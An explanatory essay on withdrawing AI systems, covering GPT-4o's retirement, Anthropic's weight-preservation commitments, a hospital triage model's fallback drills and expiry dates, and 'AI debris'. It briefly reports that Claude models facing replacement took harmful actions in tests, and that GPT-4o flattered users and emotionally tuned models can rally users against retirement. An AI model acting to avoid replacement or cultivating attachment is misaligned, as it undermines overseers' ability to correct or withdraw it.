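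A contract made it harder for Indiana to stop using a system to which it had outsourced welfare decisions. The system didn't work as promised, and thousands of people lost food stamps, medical cover or other benefits. The contractor still expected the state to keep to the agreement, and the two sides sued each other. A hospital can reduce this risk by including its conditions for retiring a system in the contract, so that it can leave without a penalty if the system repeatedly fails audits.

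The German state of Baden-Württemberg tested PRECOBS, a system for predicting burglaries, for about four years, invited independent researchers to evaluate it, and decided not to continue. Because the state had called the project a trial, officials could end it without admitting that an established service had failed.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

People can also resist a retirement because they like the system. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested, and within days the company restored it as an option for paying users.

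OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models had better personalities and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That share is small, but it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the total includes people on free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it.

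The second removal was more gradual. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised assistants until 3 April, about nine weeks after the announcement. Existing conversations moved to newer models. Software developers could still reach GPT-4o through the API, the connection that lets other programs use OpenAI's models, but not necessarily the version people knew from ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed that version from the API on 17 February, and that the latest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

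Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One person wrote that losing the model without notice was a "huge blow to business", while others mourned it as a friend.

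Lai also found that 28 per cent of posts mentioning a loss of choice demanded rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. The figure was 52 per cent among posts that described the change as forced, but there were only 31 of these. Lai suggests that companies provide archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship and 28 per cent cited the lack of an equal alternative. Only 2 per cent of all the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives or how to switch.

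Both studies sampled people who were already protesting. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each, so they show why committed users objected but not how many users cared. Posting peaked around the final retirement, even though OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and changed the newer models in response to complaints. Notice gives people time to move their work, but it may do little for those who believe nothing can replace the retired model.

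It is also unclear whether the newer models were colder, as many users said. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and found that empathy was not the difference. It also describes one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. GPT-4o had already shown that rewarding popular answers could produce flattery. If attached users could block a retirement, the models best at winning affection would be the hardest to withdraw.

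A company should still take users' attachment to a model into account. Suddenly removing the model can harm a person who relies on it for comfort, even if relying on it was unwise. A longer transition would reduce that harm, but it would also keep people exposed to whatever made the model worth retiring. A longer transition is therefore easier to justify when a company retires a model to save money than because the model is dangerous.

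### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model again. The promise also covers future models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company.

Anthropic gives four reasons for retiring models carefully. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In some tests, Claude models that faced replacement and had no other way to object took harmful actions to avoid it, so Anthropic hopes making retirement less final will make such behaviour less likely. Its most speculative reason is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

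Storing a model's weights costs little, but the cost of running old models for the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic therefore promises to keep the weights of retired models but doesn't promise to keep the models available to the public. When it retires a model, it also interviews the model about its development and use, and writes a report. It records any preferences the model expresses but doesn't promise to act on them.

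Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter after it expressed interest in sharing its reflections. The company hasn't promised the same for other models. It also acknowledges that the context of an interview can bias a model's answers.

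The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise as going beyond anything seen at other labs but wanted practical ways to keep using old models. Storing the weights also lets a developer reverse a retirement if the replacement is worse. But the weights have to be protected from theft for as long as they exist, and if they contain memorised personal data, a promise to keep them indefinitely could conflict with a duty to delete that data.

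### Why withdrawal becomes harder

When the referral hospital launched its model, doctors still read all 200 letters a week, so switching the model off would not have added to their reading. Suppose that two years later the hospital receives 4,000 letters a week and doctors read 30 per cent of them, which takes 40 hours. Without the model, they would need about another 93 hours a week to read the rest.

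If the hospital can't find those hours, 2,800 letters go unread each week, and the backlog reaches 11,200 after four weeks. If the hospital then brings in enough doctors to read 5,000 letters a week, they would need about 11 weeks to clear the backlog, because 4,000 new letters keep arriving each week. If one letter in ten is urgent, the backlog would include about 1,100 urgent letters at its peak, and nobody would know which ones they were.

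Hiring alone may not let the hospital go back to sorting letters without the model. The evidence on whether doctors lose skills after using AI is mixed, but new hires would need training from people who remember how to do the sorting themselves. The hospital may also have given the old sorting team's office, budget and software to someone else.

Other systems can depend on the model too. If managers use its labels to plan staffing and another program uses them to book appointments, losing the labels disrupts both tasks. A program that treats a missing label as "routine" would be worse than one that stops, because it would delay urgent patients without warning.

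These difficulties affect whether a hospital retires a model as well as how it does so. A committee that knows the hospital can't cope without the model has a strong reason to interpret bad audit results generously. The hospital may then keep a model it should have withdrawn, even if its retirement rule is good, its committee is honest and its measurements are accurate.

### Drills and expiry dates

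One remedy is to practise working without the system. OSFI's guideline calls for contingency plans but doesn't explicitly require institutions to rehearse them. An untested plan may depend on a doctor who has left or a spreadsheet that no longer opens.

The hospital could hold a drill every three months in which doctors sort one day's letters by hand. At 800 letters a day, this would take about 27 hours of reading instead of the usual eight, so four drills a year would add about 75 hours. The model could keep running during the drill, with its results hidden from the doctors. If the doctors get 4 per cent of letters wrong and the model 2 per cent, they would disagree on at most 48 letters, and someone could check those the same day to protect patients.

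Hiding the labels from a few doctors tests only their skills. A full drill also tests whether enough people are available, whether they finish in time and whether connected systems still work without the labels. It may also reveal a department that nobody knew was using the labels.

But a hospital can get through a one-day drill by borrowing staff from other work, which it couldn't do for a month. A week-long drill would be a better test, but it would take about 93 extra hours, enough for about 190 half-hour appointments. The hospital has to decide whether the protection is worth those delays, and a smaller hospital might reasonably test a single clinic.

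A second remedy is an expiry date, which ends permission to use the model unless someone renews it. A review schedule alone lets a model stay in use even if its review is late. The hospital could approve the model for two years and require a full reassessment before renewal. This would shift the burden of proof from the model's critics to the people who want to keep it.

An expiry date can cause harm if the hospital fails to renew the system for a trivial reason, such as a cancelled committee meeting. A short emergency extension would prevent that, but it should be allowed only once and require approval from someone outside the project. Expiry dates also create extra work even when a system is safe, and renewal can become a formality.

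Neither remedy works well alone. If the hospital has no usable fallback, the committee will renew the model whatever the evidence. The hospital could therefore make a successful drill a condition of renewal and have the supplier's contract end on the same date as the approval. If the drill fails, the hospital might still need a short extension, but it would have to spend that time rebuilding the fallback.

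### What remains after withdrawal

An AI system can still affect decisions after an organisation switches it off. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, calls what remains of such a system "AI debris" and divides it into six kinds, each with a question for auditors. The last column gives examples from the referral hospital.

| Kind | Question | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution, even if the system never affected them? | Family doctors phone to check every referral |
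| Accountability | Can the institution name someone responsible for putting things right? | Complaints about the old model belong to nobody |
| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? | Newer doctors have never sorted letters by hand |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | Old labels remain in patients' files |
| Procedure | Does the work still assume the system's output? | The staffing forecast still needs a count of urgent labels |
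| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its decisions? | A patient with a wrongly labelled letter is still waiting |

Wrong labels left by an old model can make its replacement less accurate. Over two years at 4,000 letters a week, the hospital's model would label 416,000 letters. If 1 per cent of the labels were wrong and nobody corrected them, about 4,200 mistakes would remain in the records. A new model trained on those labels could learn to repeat the mistakes, and a test on the same records would mark them as correct. The hospital can limit this by recording which labels came from a model and which a doctor confirmed.

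Frimpong's evidence is much weaker for some kinds of debris than for others. One of the two cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017 and then abandoned. The tool had learned from past hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Recruiters saw its recommendations, but Frimpong acknowledges that no public evidence shows whether the tool affected how they judged applicants afterwards.

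The other case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is much better documented. The government resigned in January 2021, after the tax administration had withdrawn its model. Reports that year indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. This shows that harm can last long after a system is withdrawn, but it is hard to say how much of that harm came from the model and how much from harsh rules and officials' decisions.

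The definition is also very broad. A hospital might sensibly keep a letter template that it improved for the model, but the template could count as debris under Frimpong's definition. An auditor therefore needs to check whether a remnant does harm, as well as whether it exists. Frimpong suggests combining the six kinds into an index, but nobody has yet validated the proposed indicators. It is unknown whether two auditors would give the same organisation similar scores, or whether high scores predict later harm.

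The questions are still a useful checklist, and some are easy to answer. The hospital can count old labels in its records and test whether doctors can sort letters. Public distrust is much harder to trace to one model. OSFI already expects institutions to monitor how retiring a model affects whatever depended on it, which partly overlaps with these questions.

Frimpong also proposes a withdrawal procedure in which an organisation would preserve the system's decisions, review incidents, check its data and working practices, offer redress and name an officer responsible for the remaining risks. Frimpong recognises that this produces evidence that others could use against the organisation in court. Organisations with the least to hide are the most likely to follow a voluntary procedure, so Frimpong recommends that regulators or large buyers require it, with some legal protection for people who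 report failures in good faith, as in aviation. That protection would have to leave patients and benefit claimants harmed by the system free to seek compensation.
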